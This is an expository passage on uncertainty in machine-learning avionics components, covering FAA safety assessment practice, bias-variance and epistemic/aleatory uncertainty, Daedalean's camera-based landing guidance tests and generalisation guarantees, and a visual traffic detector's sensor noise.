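# Sources of uncertainty in machine-learning components of safety-critical avionics

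## How aircraft safety is analysed, and where a learned component is uncertain

Avionics are an aircraft's electronic systems, including its navigation, displays, flight-control computers and warning systems. Engineers are building some experimental ones around machine learning, in which a program works out its rule from examples instead of following one written by a programmer. Published designs find a runway in a camera image, spot other aircraft, or recognise a no-entry sign beside a taxiway. The learned component of such a system is the trained model, together with the processing immediately before and after it and the hardware it runs on.

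A learned component will sometimes be wrong, for very different reasons. The camera adds noise. The training examples may be scarce or come from the wrong airports, and the people who label them make mistakes. A model can be too simple for its task, or so flexible that it fits chance patterns in its training examples. Errors can also occur several times in a row, so that checking again a tenth of a second later doesn't help. A company that wants to put such a component in an aircraft has to address all of these problems in a safety argument, which is a reasoned case, backed by evidence, that the system meets its safety objectives.

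Civil aviation already has a settled procedure for building that case. It predates these designs, but some of it applies to them without difficulty.

### From functions to probabilities

*System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes the safety analysis procedure for large transport aeroplanes. It is guidance, so a manufacturer may propose another method. Its severity classes and probability terms match the European ones.

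The FAA defines a failure as any occurrence after which a part no longer works as intended, whether it stops or keeps operating incorrectly. A failure condition is the resulting state of the aircraft and the people in it, given the phase of flight, the weather and outside events. For example, if an altimeter stops working while the crew is flying in cloud near the ground, the failure is the loss of the altimeter and the failure condition is that the crew has no altitude reading in that situation.

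Safety analysis starts with a functional hazard assessment, in which analysts list the functions of the aircraft and each of its systems, then work out what would happen if each function were lost or went wrong. They do this early, mostly from experience and judgement, and focus more on the operational effect of a failure than on its mechanism. The FAA gives the example of a system that predicts windshear, a sudden change of wind ahead of the aircraft. Its software may be complex, but its possible failures can be grouped into false alerts, misleading information and the loss of any prediction. Similarly, a runway detector can report no runway or report one in the wrong place. Analysts can identify these failures without understanding the neural network, so machine learning leaves this step largely unchanged. Severity depends partly on whether the crew would notice the failure in time, so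 a plausible wrong position is usually worse than a missing one.

Each failure condition then gets a severity class, and each class has a ceiling on how often the condition may occur.

| Severity class | Typical effect | Allowed likelihood | Ceiling per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No requirement | None |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, slightly more work for the crew | Probable | About 10⁻³ |
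| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possible injuries | Remote | About 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, crew too stretched for reliable work, or a few serious or fatal injuries | Extremely remote | About 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | About 10⁻⁹ |

The ceiling is the safety objective for that failure condition. It is an average, the number of times analysts expect the condition to occur over the working life of every aircraft of the type, divided by the total hours those aircraft fly. The FAA asks for no calculation for minor conditions. If a condition matters only in one phase, such as landing, the analyst calculates its probability per flight and divides by one hour, however long the flight, so that time in cruise doesn't lower the result.

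The figure of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour comes from a rough calculation that the FAA recounts. In the 1960s the British authority, working on Concorde, estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That left 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system hazards together. Checking every hazard against one shared total was impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹. The FAA keeps the number because aircraft designed this way have had an acceptable safety record. It also requires that no single failure lead to a catastrophic condition, however improbable that failure is.

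In the next step, the preliminary system safety assessment, analysts trace how failures of parts in the proposed design could produce each failure condition, and from this they work out how much of the ceiling each part may use up. They usually use a fault tree, a diagram with the failure condition at the top and the combinations of events that would cause it below. The analyst adds the probabilities of two events if either is enough (a close approximation when both are small) and multiplies them if both must happen. In one of the FAA's examples, one part fails at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour and another at 10⁻⁶ per hour. Over a 2.5-hour flight, their failure probabilities are 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, and the probability of losing both is the product, 1.25 × 10⁻¹⁰.

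Ordinary parts can reach 10⁻⁹ if the probabilities of two failures are multiplied, but this is valid only if the failures are independent. The FAA treats failures as a single failure unless they can be shown to be independent, and it asks for a separate analysis to look for shared causes. Its examples include a sensor that feeds several systems, which matters a good deal for designs that depend entirely on one camera. Once the design is final, a system safety assessment checks that it meets the requirements, and an aircraft-level assessment checks all the systems together.

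Four documents give detailed guidance. SAE International's *ARP4761A Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft* (2023) covers the assessment and its methods, including fault trees, but not security threats or aircraft already in service. SAE's ARP4754B (2023) covers the development of aircraft and systems, including how requirements pass from the aircraft down to its individual items. DO-178C, which the standards body RTCA issued in 2011, covers airborne software, and DO-254, from 2000, covers airborne electronic hardware.

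### Hardware, software and trained models

A fault tree needs a probability for each basic event at the bottom. For hardware, engineers can estimate these probabilities because valves wear and solder cracks, and with enough units in service they can count failures per hour. Software doesn't wear. When it goes wrong, the cause is a mistake in the requirements, design or code that was there from the start. The FAA calls this an error and distinguishes it from a failure, although an error can cause a failure.

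Engineers can find such errors in a simple system by testing everything it can do. This is impossible for a complex system, either because they cannot list every state or because the tests would never end. Aviation therefore relies on development assurance, a set of planned activities that give adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors. The development assurance level indicates how rigorous these activities must be, based on how severe the effects of a failure would be. The levels run from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for functions whose failure would not affect safety.

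*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) explains that hardware has numerical safety objectives, whereas DO-178C and DO-254, the standards for software and programmable hardware, exclude failure probability by design. Both approaches depend on severity, so a worse effect means a lower permitted probability and a higher assurance level.

A trained model does not fit neatly into either of them, and explaining why requires some vocabulary. A neural network, the usual kind of model for images, is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. In supervised learning, engineers collect training images and give each one a label, which is their record of the right answer, or ground truth. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters step by step to reduce the loss, which measures how far the model's answers are from the labels.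 Afterwards, the engineers evaluate the model on test images that were not used in training. The task is called classification if the answer is a category ("runway" or "no runway") and regression if it is a quantity, such as a distance.

A model whose parameters stay fixed after training is deterministic, so the same image always produces the same output, whether right or wrong. An assurance level does not settle whether that output is correct, because software assurance compares an implementation with written requirements, and most of the requirement for a learned component consists of data. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the data specify what correct functioning is, and this specification is always incomplete because nobody can collect every possible input. An inspector could check every line of the code that runs a network,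 find no faults, and still know very little about whether the network will detect a particular runway at dusk.

The inputs, meanwhile, vary all the time. No two approaches produce the same pixels. Some of the images that turn up will be ones the model gets wrong, and those turn up with a certain frequency, so the errors have a frequency too. Pai turns this into a definition. The failure probability of a fixed model is the summed probability of all the inputs it answers incorrectly:

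P(failure) = Σₓ 1(x) · P(x)

Here x ranges over every possible input, P(x) is the probability that x occurs, and 1(x) is 1 if the model's answer to x is wrong and 0 if it is right. The only randomness is in which input occurs.

Suppose a runway detector receives four kinds of picture: clear daylight (80% of the time), dusk (15%), low sun in the lens (4%) and a snow-covered runway (1%). If it is always right on the first two and always wrong on the others, its failure probability is 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05. At a northern airport in January, where snow makes up 30% of the pictures and low sun 10%, the same detector with the same parameters has a failure probability of 0.40. A failure probability therefore applies only to a particular model under particular operating conditions. The description of those conditions is called the operational design domain.

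Determinism also makes redundancy less effective. Two identical pumps rarely fail in the same minute, but two copies of a network give the same output for the same image, so when one is wrong, both are. The second copy protects against a computer failure but not against the network's own errors, so the analyst cannot multiply the copies' error probabilities as if they were independent.

Pai acknowledges that putting such a number into a fault tree departs from normal practice, since the trees in ARP4761A allow only hardware failures at the bottom. He argues that the arithmetic of a fault tree needs only a probability, which the definition supplies, and that he uses the tree to set requirements, not to prove that a model has met them. This defence seems right, but it doesn't resolve the uncertainty in P(x), because nobody knows exactly how often each image will occur in service. Pai shows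 that for a yes-or-no classifier the failure probability equals the generalisation error, which is the expected error on inputs drawn from the operational design domain, including inputs that are new to the model. Engineers cannot calculate this error, so they estimate it from test images, and the accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely those images resemble real flights.

For regression, someone must first decide how large an error counts as a failure, because a predicted distance is almost never exactly right. Pai leaves regression to future work. When he wrote, a joint committee of SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE was still drafting a standard for learned components.

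### One image, from lens to output

When a camera in the nose of an aircraft captures a frame on final approach, the lens and sensor chip turn the scene into numbers. Pre-processing crops and rescales the image so that the model receives the same kind of picture as it did in training. The model then produces an output, such as the pixel positions of the runway's four corners. Post-processing may compute the aircraft's position from those corners, discard impossible values, or withhold a detection until several frames give consistent results.

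Sensor noise, the random or systematic difference between the scene and the sensor's data, arises in the lens and the chip. Data quality depends on choices made long before the flight about which airports, seasons and times of day to include in the training and test sets, and how carefully to record where each picture came from. Label noise also arises at that stage, when the person drawing boxes around runways misses one, places a box badly or gives it the wrong label. Model capacity, the range of functions a model can represent, depends on the network size and structure that engineers choose. Time correlation matters in post-processing because successive frames contain almost the same scene, so a model that misses the runway in one frame will probably miss it in the next.

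Faults in the data are the easiest of these to overlook, since the test images often come from the same collection as the training images. The National Academies mention a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background to identify bears. Such a system scores well if the test images also show bears in snow.

Pai notes that frames from one camera are identically distributed but not independent. Because the frames are correlated in time, ten that agree count for far fewer than ten separate observations, and how many fewer depends on how quickly the scene changes. Requiring several frames to agree therefore adds less redundancy than it would if the frames were independent.

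### Sorting the uncertainty

The oldest way to classify these uncertainties is by whether learning more would reduce them. Aleatory uncertainty would remain even with more data or a better model of the same kind. For example, if fog scatters the light from the runway edge before it reaches the lens, no amount of training can recover the lost information. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and more or better data could reduce it. A network trained only on summer pictures has epistemic uncertainty about snow.

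Statistics has a related split for a model's error on unseen data, which Kläs (2018), in *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning*, describes. For squared error it is an exact sum:

expected error = bias² + variance + irreducible error

Bias is the systematic error that remains because the model is too simple for the task, and a model with too much bias underfits. Variance is how much the model's answers would change if it were trained on a different data set. A model with too much variance overfits, meaning that it has fitted peculiarities of its training examples. More training data lowers variance. More model capacity lowers bias but tends to raise variance, so designers look for a balance. Irreducible error does not depend on the model. Roughly, bias and variance are epistemic, and irreducible error is aleatory.

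Whether an uncertainty is aleatory or epistemic depends on what is held fixed. Noise from a cheap camera is aleatory for the team that trains the network, because training cannot remove it, but the aircraft manufacturer can remove some of it by buying a better camera. The modelling team can therefore stop working on an uncertainty classed as aleatory, but others may still be able to reduce it.

Evidence can also be uncertain. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, borrow a four-level scale that shows where uncertainty can no longer be quantified. Suppose a detector makes 5 errors on 500 independent test images. The first level is randomness in the world, which a variance can describe. The second is doubt about the measured error rate of 1%, which a confidence interval can express, here roughly 0.3% to 2.3%. The third is doubt about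 whether the evidence is complete. If all 500 images came from one airport, the interval is correct for that airport but doesn't measure the error rate at others. At the fourth level, nobody knows enough about the structure of the problem to give reliable figures, and only qualitative judgement is left. The numerical ceilings in a fault tree encourage engineers to work at the first two levels, but much of the difficulty with learned components is at the third.

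Kläs and Vollmer proposed a more practical division in 2018, which they drew as the layers of an onion. Kläs restates it using the example of road-sign recognition. The core is model fit, the error that remains when the model gets good input of the kind it was made for. The next layer is data quality, the additional uncertainty from poor input during use, such as a dark or blurred picture. The outer layer is scope compliance, the additional uncertainty when somebody uses the model outside the conditions for which its developers trained and tested it. A recogniser of German signs is outside its scope on an American road. It also goes out of scope in Germany over time, because the authorities change the signs; they introduced, changed or dropped more than forty in 2017.

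In most aviation work, "data quality" describes how accurate, complete, traceable and representative a dataset is. Kläs and Vollmer use it for the quality of the input the model receives in operation, so "input quality" is a clearer name for their layer. Sensor noise belongs to input quality, while model capacity and label noise belong to model fit. Time correlation has no obvious place in the three layers, because they classify uncertainty in single outputs and correlation is a property of a sequence.

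The layers also overlap. Suppose a landing system's operational design domain requires visibility of at least 5 kilometres. Mist cuts it to 4.8, the image loses contrast, and the model misses the runway. This is an input-quality error, because a sharper image would probably have given the right answer, but it is also a scope error, because the system should not have been in use. An input-quality error calls for a better camera or more training images taken in mist, while a scope error is a matter for whoever was supposed to check the visibility. If an analyst gives each layer its own share of the permitted failure probability, the analysis counts this miss twice, or not at all if each team assumes the other has counted it.

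An automatic visibility check may not be a sufficient safeguard. The National Academies point out that detectors of this kind make their own errors when they also rely on machine learning. If the check uses the same misty image as the model, both can fail from the same cause. Under the FAA's rule, an analyst must count these as a single failure unless the analyst can show that the two are independent.

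## Camera-based landing guidance: classifying the sources, and uncertainty from the model itself

Daedalean, a Zurich company founded in 2016, has developed a system that guides a small aircraft towards a runway using images from a single camera. Two aviation authorities studied the system with the company. In their reports, they trace the sources of error in its neural networks and work out how much a test can prove about how the networks will perform on new images.

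The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the first report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks*, in March 2020. It used the landing system as an example for learning assurance, a planned set of activities for showing that a trained model meets its requirements. Engineers usually draw the development of an aircraft system as a V, which runs down from requirements to implementation and up again through verification. Machine learning adds a second dip, making a W. The sequel, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), describes the steps. In the first dip, a team collects and labels data, trains several models and chooses one. At the middle peak, it evaluates that model on test images it did not use to make the choice. In the second dip, it moves the model onto the aircraft's computer and evaluates it again,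 because the conversion can change its performance. A final check confirms that the data matched the requirements and that the team used the data correctly.

The FAA's project with Daedalean ran from September 2020 to September 2021. In *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland*, Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues (2021) took a flying prototype through the W-shaped process, but they did not prepare a test set because the design was still changing. They used validation images instead. A team compares candidate models on its validation images during development, so results on those images tend to overstate the chosen model's performance. Daedalean also made the measurements itself, although FAA staff observed the flight tests from the cabin.

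### From an image to a position

The system is for daytime landings in good weather on paved, marked runways. It should work from 2 to 0.3 nautical miles (3.7 to 0.6 kilometres) before the runway, when visibility is at least 4 kilometres and the sun is more than 5 degrees above the horizon.

The camera delivers six 12-megapixel images a second. One neural network, the detector, draws a box around each runway it finds, and conventional software follows the boxes from frame to frame. Once the pilot has chosen a runway, the software cuts out the area around it, rescales this crop to 128 by 128 pixels and passes it to another network, the extractor. The extractor outputs six numbers that describe the runway's shape in the picture. Two give the vanishing point, where the runway's sidelines would meet; three are angles; and one is the distance to the threshold, the near end of the runway. An exact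 formula then converts the six numbers into the aircraft's position and orientation.

Locating the runway's four corners can be unreliable because trees can hide a corner. Altitude also depends on the angle between the sidelines, so a small error in one corner produces a large error in altitude. A single camera can't distinguish a narrow runway nearby from a wide one further away, so the formula needs the true width, which comes from a database. A Kalman filter then smooths the result by combining each new measurement with a prediction from the aircraft's earlier motion.

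Balduzzi and colleagues analyse two uses of this guidance. When it appears on a display for a pilot who can see the runway, wrong guidance without a warning is a major failure condition. When it steers an autopilot with no human checking, the same error is catastrophic because the aircraft could fly into the ground. The autopilot use requires development assurance level A instead of C, as well as an independent monitor, even though the network and its error rate may be the same.

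### Eighteen approaches in Florida

On 31 March 2021 the team flew eighteen approaches over two flights in a Cessna 182 with the camera under its right wing. Some of the runways were more familiar than others, as the training data included 25 approaches to runway 10 at Sebastian, two to runway 23 there, and none to Vero Beach. The pilot also deliberately made hard turns, flew some unusually steep approaches and continued into the evening.

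On the first approach, to the familiar runway at Sebastian, the system engaged about 1.9 nautical miles out. Its guidance stayed within 0.3 degrees of the GPS track for most of the descent. GPS was the best reference the team had, and they assigned it an uncertainty of 10 metres, so part of the difference may be GPS error.

The failures had different causes. During hard turns the system lost the runway for a few seconds, because the slow onboard computer ran the detector only once every 1.4 seconds. On two of the four approaches to runway 12L at Vero Beach, a parallel runway came into view first and the system never settled on the right one. Its uncertainty estimate was very high, so it gave no guidance. Between airports it briefly tracked a river whose two bridges looked like the ends of a runway.

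Runway 12R at Vero Beach was also new to the networks, and the sun shone into the lens, but the guidance worked on every approach. On the first approach, the distance and altitude estimates were slightly too low because the database had the wrong runway width. For example, if the database gave a width of 30 metres for a runway 32 metres wide, every distance estimate would be about 6% too short. The glide angle would still be right, because it depends on the ratio of altitude to distance, and both shrink by the same factor.

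After sunset, the system engaged later as the light faded. The FAA pilots reported seeing the runway when the system didn't detect it. The camera had a fixed aperture and an exposure limit of 5 milliseconds, so its images were darker than the pilots' view. Some of these approaches were also outside the operational design domain.

Eighteen approaches on one day are enough to find problems like these but far too few to establish a failure rate. The designers also intended to include a monitor for unfamiliar images, but the prototype lacked it.

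### Where each uncertainty belongs

Balduzzi and colleagues treat the network as a sensor that gives imprecise readings, and divide its uncertainty into epistemic and aleatory. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's bias or variance, a division they take from the 2020 report. It can also indicate missing data or a badly described operational design domain. They expect variance to be the main concern for deep networks, which have very many parameters.

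They split the aleatory part further, into uncertainty from the aircraft's position and from the image conditions. A distant runway covers few pixels and its sidelines look almost parallel, so any model or person would have trouble measuring the angle between them. Fog and poor light make the measurement harder at every distance.

The labels also contain errors. Balduzzi and colleagues write each label as the correct answer plus a small error, which should average zero. If annotators always marked the threshold slightly too far back, the network would learn to do the same, and a test against labels from the same annotators would not reveal it. The 2020 report had already adapted the quality requirements for aeronautical databases to this problem. In that report, accuracy means small errors in collection and labelling, and completeness means enough images, sampled in the same proportions as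 they will occur in operation.

The FAA report describes countermeasures in the order of the development process. Arranged by source, the main ones are these:

| Source of error | Type | Countermeasure in the landing system |
|---|---|---|
| Fog, glare or poor light | Aleatory | Checks on brightness, contrast and sharpness; a larger reported uncertainty |
| Distance and viewing angle | Aleatory | Limits on where the system operates; filtering over successive frames |
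| Wrong labels | Aleatory and epistemic | Written labelling rules; inspection of a random sample from each batch |
| Gaps in the data | Epistemic | Coverage analysis, more flights, synthetic images |
| Network too simple or too flexible | Epistemic | Repeated training, with a comparison of training and validation errors |
| Wrong runway width | Outside the network | Quality standards for the runway database |

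The system also estimates the two types of uncertainty during flight. The extractor actually consists of four networks with the same structure, which started training from different random parameters. Each one outputs its answer and the variance it expects around that answer. For a single output, the combined variance is

total variance = average of the four variances + average squared distance of the four answers from their mean

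The first term represents aleatory uncertainty and the second epistemic uncertainty. Suppose the four networks estimate an angle as 9.8, 10.0, 10.2 and 10.4 degrees, each with a variance of 0.04. The mean is 10.1 degrees, and the variance of the estimates adds 0.05, so the total variance is 0.09 and the standard deviation is 0.3 degrees.

Disagreement among the four networks is an incomplete measure of epistemic uncertainty because they all learned from the same images, so they can share a bias and agree on a wrong answer. Balduzzi and colleagues say that a full assessment would have to justify the assumption that the networks fail in different ways.

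### Bias, variance and model capacity

Model capacity is the source of epistemic uncertainty that designers control most directly. Kläs describes a split of the error into bias, variance and irreducible error, and deriving it helps show which parts change with capacity.

Let f(x) be the correct output for image x. The recorded answer is y = f(x) + ε, where the noise ε has mean zero and variance σ². Training on a dataset D gives a model with the output f_D(x), and a different dataset of the same size would have given a slightly different one. Let g(x) be the average output over all such datasets. The model's error is then a sum of three parts:

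y − f_D(x) = ε + [f(x) − g(x)] + [g(x) − f_D(x)]

When this is squared and averaged over the noise and the datasets, the cross terms vanish, because ε and the last bracket both average zero and are independent of each other. What remains is

expected squared error = σ² + [f(x) − g(x)]² + average of [f_D(x) − g(x)]²

These terms are the irreducible noise, the squared bias and the variance. Capacity affects only the last two. For example, suppose the correct angle is 10 degrees and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3 degrees.

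| Network | Average output | Standard deviation between datasets | Noise | Squared bias | Variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 11.0 | 0.2 | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 1.13 |
| Medium | 10.3 | 0.4 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Large | 10.1 | 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.74 |

The medium network is best here. With sixteen times as many images, the standard deviations might fall to a quarter of their current values, as they would for a simple average. The totals would then be 1.09, 0.19 and 0.14, and the large network would be best. The right capacity therefore depends on how much data the team has.

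Some of the noise might disappear with a larger crop, because shrinking the runway to 128 by 128 pixels can throw away detail that the camera recorded.

Developers can't train on every possible dataset, so they infer bias and variance from two errors they can measure. A high error on the training images suggests bias, and an error that is much higher on the validation images than on the training images suggests variance. Balduzzi and colleagues demonstrate this with four successive attempts to train the runway detector.

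In the first attempt the training error fell steadily while the validation error rose, which is overfitting. The team then chose a simpler network and applied more augmentation, which adds altered copies of training images, for example rotated or brightened ones. Both errors fell, but they ended higher than before and a gap remained. For the third attempt the team varied the learning rate, the size of the steps in which training adjusts the parameters. The gap shrank, but the network missed its target and began to overfit towards the end. More augmentation and a lower learning rate finally brought the two errors close together and met the target. The sequence shows that a smaller network isn't automatically better, but it doesn't isolate the effect of capacity, because the team often changed several things at once.

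Counting parameters is also a poor way to judge capacity. Each of the four extractor networks has about 2.25 million parameters, while the project had about 230,000 real and synthetic images. Augmentation produced about 100 million training examples, but these are variations on the same scenes. A network of this size could in principle memorise its training images, but Balduzzi and colleagues note that deep networks usually perform well on new images anyway, which makes it hard to derive useful guarantees from their capacity.

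### What a performance guarantee promises

The W-shaped process is meant to support a statement of the following form:

P(operational error < measured error + m) > 1 − δ

The operational error is the generalisation error, and m is a margin that shrinks as the amount of data grows. The small probability δ allows for a sample that happens to make the model look better than it is. It is not the failure rate of the landing system, since a model with an error rate of 1% could have a guarantee with δ = 10⁻⁷.

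If the measured error comes from the training images, the margin has to be large, because training selected this model precisely for doing well on them. One solution is to choose a margin that would hold for every model that training could have selected. For answers that are simply right or wrong, a textbook version is

m = √( ln(N/δ) / 2n )

where N is the number of possible models and n is the number of independent images. An extractor network with 2.25 million parameters, each stored in 32 bits, has 72 million bits, so N is 2 to the power of 72 million and its logarithm is about 50 million. With 200,000 images the margin is about 11. Since an error rate can't be higher than 1, a guarantee that it is below 11 is worthless. Getting the margin down to 0.01 would take about 250 billion independent images.

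The bound is so loose because it has to hold for every model in the family, including networks that have merely memorised their training images. Newer methods use properties of the particular network that training produced. For instance, if a compressed version works nearly as well, the calculation only has to cover models that fit into the smaller number of bits. But even a margin of 0.1 with 200,000 images would require compressing the network from 72 million bits to fewer than 6,000. Balduzzi and colleagues cite a 2019 result for ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, in which the bound guaranteed an accuracy of just over 5% for a network that scored 65% on validation images.

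Later research has refined these methods, but the difficulty remains. The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), a study for EASA by Airbus Protect and two partners, updated the 2020 report's overview of generalisation bounds. It warns that some measures based on the size of a network's parameters correlate negatively with generalisation, so a team using one to choose between networks could pick the worse one.

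A held-out test set avoids the problem. The model is already fixed when the team first looks at the test images, so N is 1 and the size of the network no longer matters. With 10,000 independent test images and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 1.2 percentage points. This works only if the test images stay out of development. Cima and colleagues allow a team to evaluate more than one model on them, but warn that without careful control this can invalidate the guarantee. A team that keeps adjusting its network after looking at the test results is gradually turning the test set into training data.

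Balduzzi and colleagues recommend using held-out data to estimate performance and capacity-based methods as an additional check for overfitting. To illustrate the use of held-out data, they divide each of the extractor's errors by the standard deviation it reported for that image and assume that the results follow a normal distribution. They also assume, optimistically by their own account, that a test set of a million images would give the same averages as their validation images. For the horizontal position of the vanishing point, the average is 0.284 reported standard deviations and the margin is about 0.029, so the true average would lie between 0.255 and 0.313. The chance that at least one of the six outputs' bounds fails would be one in ten million.

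Those margins are small, but the formula assumes that the images are independent, which would be hard to defend in a safety argument because successive frames are not. A million frames at six per second come to 46 hours of flight with a runway in view, or only about 1,850 approaches of 90 seconds each. The effective number of samples may be closer to the number of approaches than to a million. Balduzzi and colleagues estimate that 20 annotators would still need about six weeks to label the images.

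The normal distribution also fits worst at the extremes, where the dangerous errors are. A small average error is weak evidence that the guidance is rarely badly wrong. To calculate a failure probability from such errors using Pai's definition, someone would also have to decide how large an error in each output makes the guidance unsafe.

Balduzzi and colleagues also report that they left one runway out of the calculation because the model's errors there were clearly biased, probably for lack of training data. The calculation is only an illustration, but the resulting guarantee doesn't cover that runway, and a pilot landing there would get guidance with a vertical offset.

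### Errors that an average conceals

Even if the team had included the runway, the guarantee would have covered only the average over all images. Suppose a detector fails on 0.5% of images at most airports and on 50% of images at desert airports, which make up 2% of its use. Its average error rate is 0.98 × 0.5% + 0.02 × 50% ≈ 1.5%. A large random test set would give a precise estimate of that average, but the detector would still be too unreliable to use at desert airports.

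This is arguably acceptable, because aviation safety objectives are also averages over all aircraft of a type. But this average depends on the assumed share of desert landings, which would be much higher for an operator based in Arizona.

Testing by subsets reveals such problems. The team divides the operational design domain by runway, distance, weather or some other property and looks at the error in each part. Balduzzi and colleagues used six validation sets of about 2,000 images each. The table gives the extractor's errors in the angle between the runway's sidelines, measured partway through training. The values in the last column should be about 68% if the reported uncertainties are right and the errors follow a normal distribution.

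| Validation images | Median error (degrees) | 95th percentile (degrees) | Errors within one reported standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random frames from the training approaches | 0.4 | 1.8 | 78% |
| Synthetic images | 0.1 | 1.0 | 87% |
| New approaches, Buochs (Switzerland) | 0.5 | 2.0 | 77% |
| New approaches, Valkaria (Florida) | 0.4 | 1.1 | 75% |
| New approaches, Brno (Czech Republic) | 0.9 | 1.9 | 42% |
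| Runways absent from training | 1.7 | 6.6 | 22% |

The network performs well on the random frames partly because some of them were taken a fraction of a second before or after a training image. Its median error was about four times as large on runways that were not in the training data. Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that it had memorised some features of the training runways. They suggest more data from other runways, a simpler network or stronger augmentation, so they suspect both a gap in the data and too much capacity.

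The results in the last column are more worrying. Balduzzi and colleagues found that the four networks together overestimated their uncertainty over the validation data as a whole, which is safer than underestimating it. But the extractor was overconfident on unfamiliar runways, where it was least accurate, with only 22% of these errors within one reported standard deviation.

This could weaken the planned monitor for unfamiliar images, which rejects an image when the reported uncertainty is high. In tests, the monitor separated runways from false detections well. It accepted 96.4% of the crops that showed a runway, and 98.6% of the crops it accepted were genuine. An unfamiliar runway is a harder case because it looks much like the runways in the training images, so the reported uncertainty may stay low.

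Balduzzi and colleagues also examined the worst individual errors. Many came from very distant runways, where the image was blurred, or from very close ones, which were rare in the training data. Others were correct predictions scored against wrong labels. On ordinary validation frames they found a slight vertical bias, which they traced to augmentation that simulated random roll angles, although the aircraft usually approaches with its wings level.

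Subset testing needs a lot of data because every subset requires its own sample. If a team divides 10,000 independent test images equally among 20 subsets and wants all 20 guarantees to hold together at δ = 0.05, the margin for each subset is about 7.7 percentage points, compared with 1.2 for the undivided set. Dividing by several properties at once soon leaves some combinations with no images. Balduzzi and colleagues divided the range of aircraft positions into 1,000 cells and found at least one image in about 700. Most of the empty cells were positions too dangerous to fly just to collect images, such as a steep approach from far to one side.

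Dividing the data also misses any property the team has not thought of. To look for such properties, Balduzzi and colleagues blurred small squares of each image one at a time and recorded how much the calculated position changed. The extractor relied mainly on the runway's edges and corners and on the horizon, as they had hoped. At Buochs, however, it depended less on the corners and more on the surroundings as the aircraft came closer. They say such evidence supports the claim that the network uses the right features but does not prove that it will work at another airport.

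## Visual traffic detection: sensor noise and image quality

A visual traffic detection system depends heavily on what its camera can record, because another aircraft may cover only a few pixels and can appear anywhere in the sky, whereas a runway is large and stays in a known place. Daedalean and EASA used such a system as the example for their second project, which ran from July 2020 to May 2021. Cima and colleagues describe the design as it stood then, and the 2024 edition of their report only adds an appendix on graphics processors.

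Many aircraft already have a collision avoidance system, but it relies on compatible equipment in the other aircraft and misses a glider or drone that has none. A camera does not require any equipment in the other aircraft. Daedalean intends the visual system to supplement the existing one.

A camera in the aircraft's nose takes 12-megapixel colour images (4,290 by 2,800 pixels). Conventional software masks any visible parts of the aircraft, adjusts the colours to a fixed mean and standard deviation, and cuts the image into tiles of 512 by 512 pixels, with at least 54 needed to cover the whole image. A neural network then draws a box around each aircraft it finds and gives a category, such as helicopter or drone, with a confidence value. Tracking software links the boxes from frame to frame and reports the results about once a second, either to a pilot's display or to the flight computer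 of an autonomous aircraft. Both the piloted and autonomous versions are for visual flight in daylight, from an hour after sunrise to an hour before sunset.

### Sensor uncertainty and model uncertainty

Cima and colleagues distinguish uncertainty that comes from the sensor from uncertainty that comes from the model. One of their images shows a black helicopter against a bright background, which is an easy case. In another, the helicopter covers only one of 12 million pixels, so the image may not contain enough information to detect it as precisely.

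If a camera image 4,000 pixels wide spans 60 degrees, each pixel covers 0.015 degrees, or about 0.00026 radians. An aircraft with a 10-metre wingspan at a distance of 3 kilometres spans 10 ÷ 3,000 = 0.0033 radians, which is about 13 pixels. One pixel covers about 80 centimetres at that distance, so a wing 20 centimetres thick, seen from the front, fills only a quarter of a pixel's height, and sky fills the rest. Two light aircraft 3 kilometres apart, flying towards each other at 60 metres per second each, will meet in 25 seconds. A helicopter body 2 metres wide spans one pixel at about 7.6 kilometres.

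A single dark pixel doesn't show an object's shape, so it could be a helicopter, a bird or a defect in the sensor, and more training would not help the network tell them apart. A lens with a longer focal length would help, but it would also narrow the field of view.

In the same project, a network that Cima and colleagues examined identified a traffic cone as a helicopter. The network's training images included a type of helicopter whose rotor sits on a triangular mount, and the cone had a similar shape. The camera had recorded the cone clearly enough, so the error came from the model rather than from poor image quality, and more varied training images could reduce it.

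### What degrades an image

Even a perfect camera produces noisy images, because light arrives as separate photons at random moments. A pixel converts a fraction of these photons into electrons and measures the charge. As Mullan (2019), in *Calculating the Signal to Noise Ratio of a Camera*, explains, photon counts follow Poisson statistics, which means that a pixel with an average of N electrons has a standard deviation of √N. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore

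N / √N = √N

At 10,000 electrons the signal-to-noise ratio is 100, and at 100 electrons it is 10. Dimming the light by a factor of 100 makes the image ten times noisier relative to its brightness.

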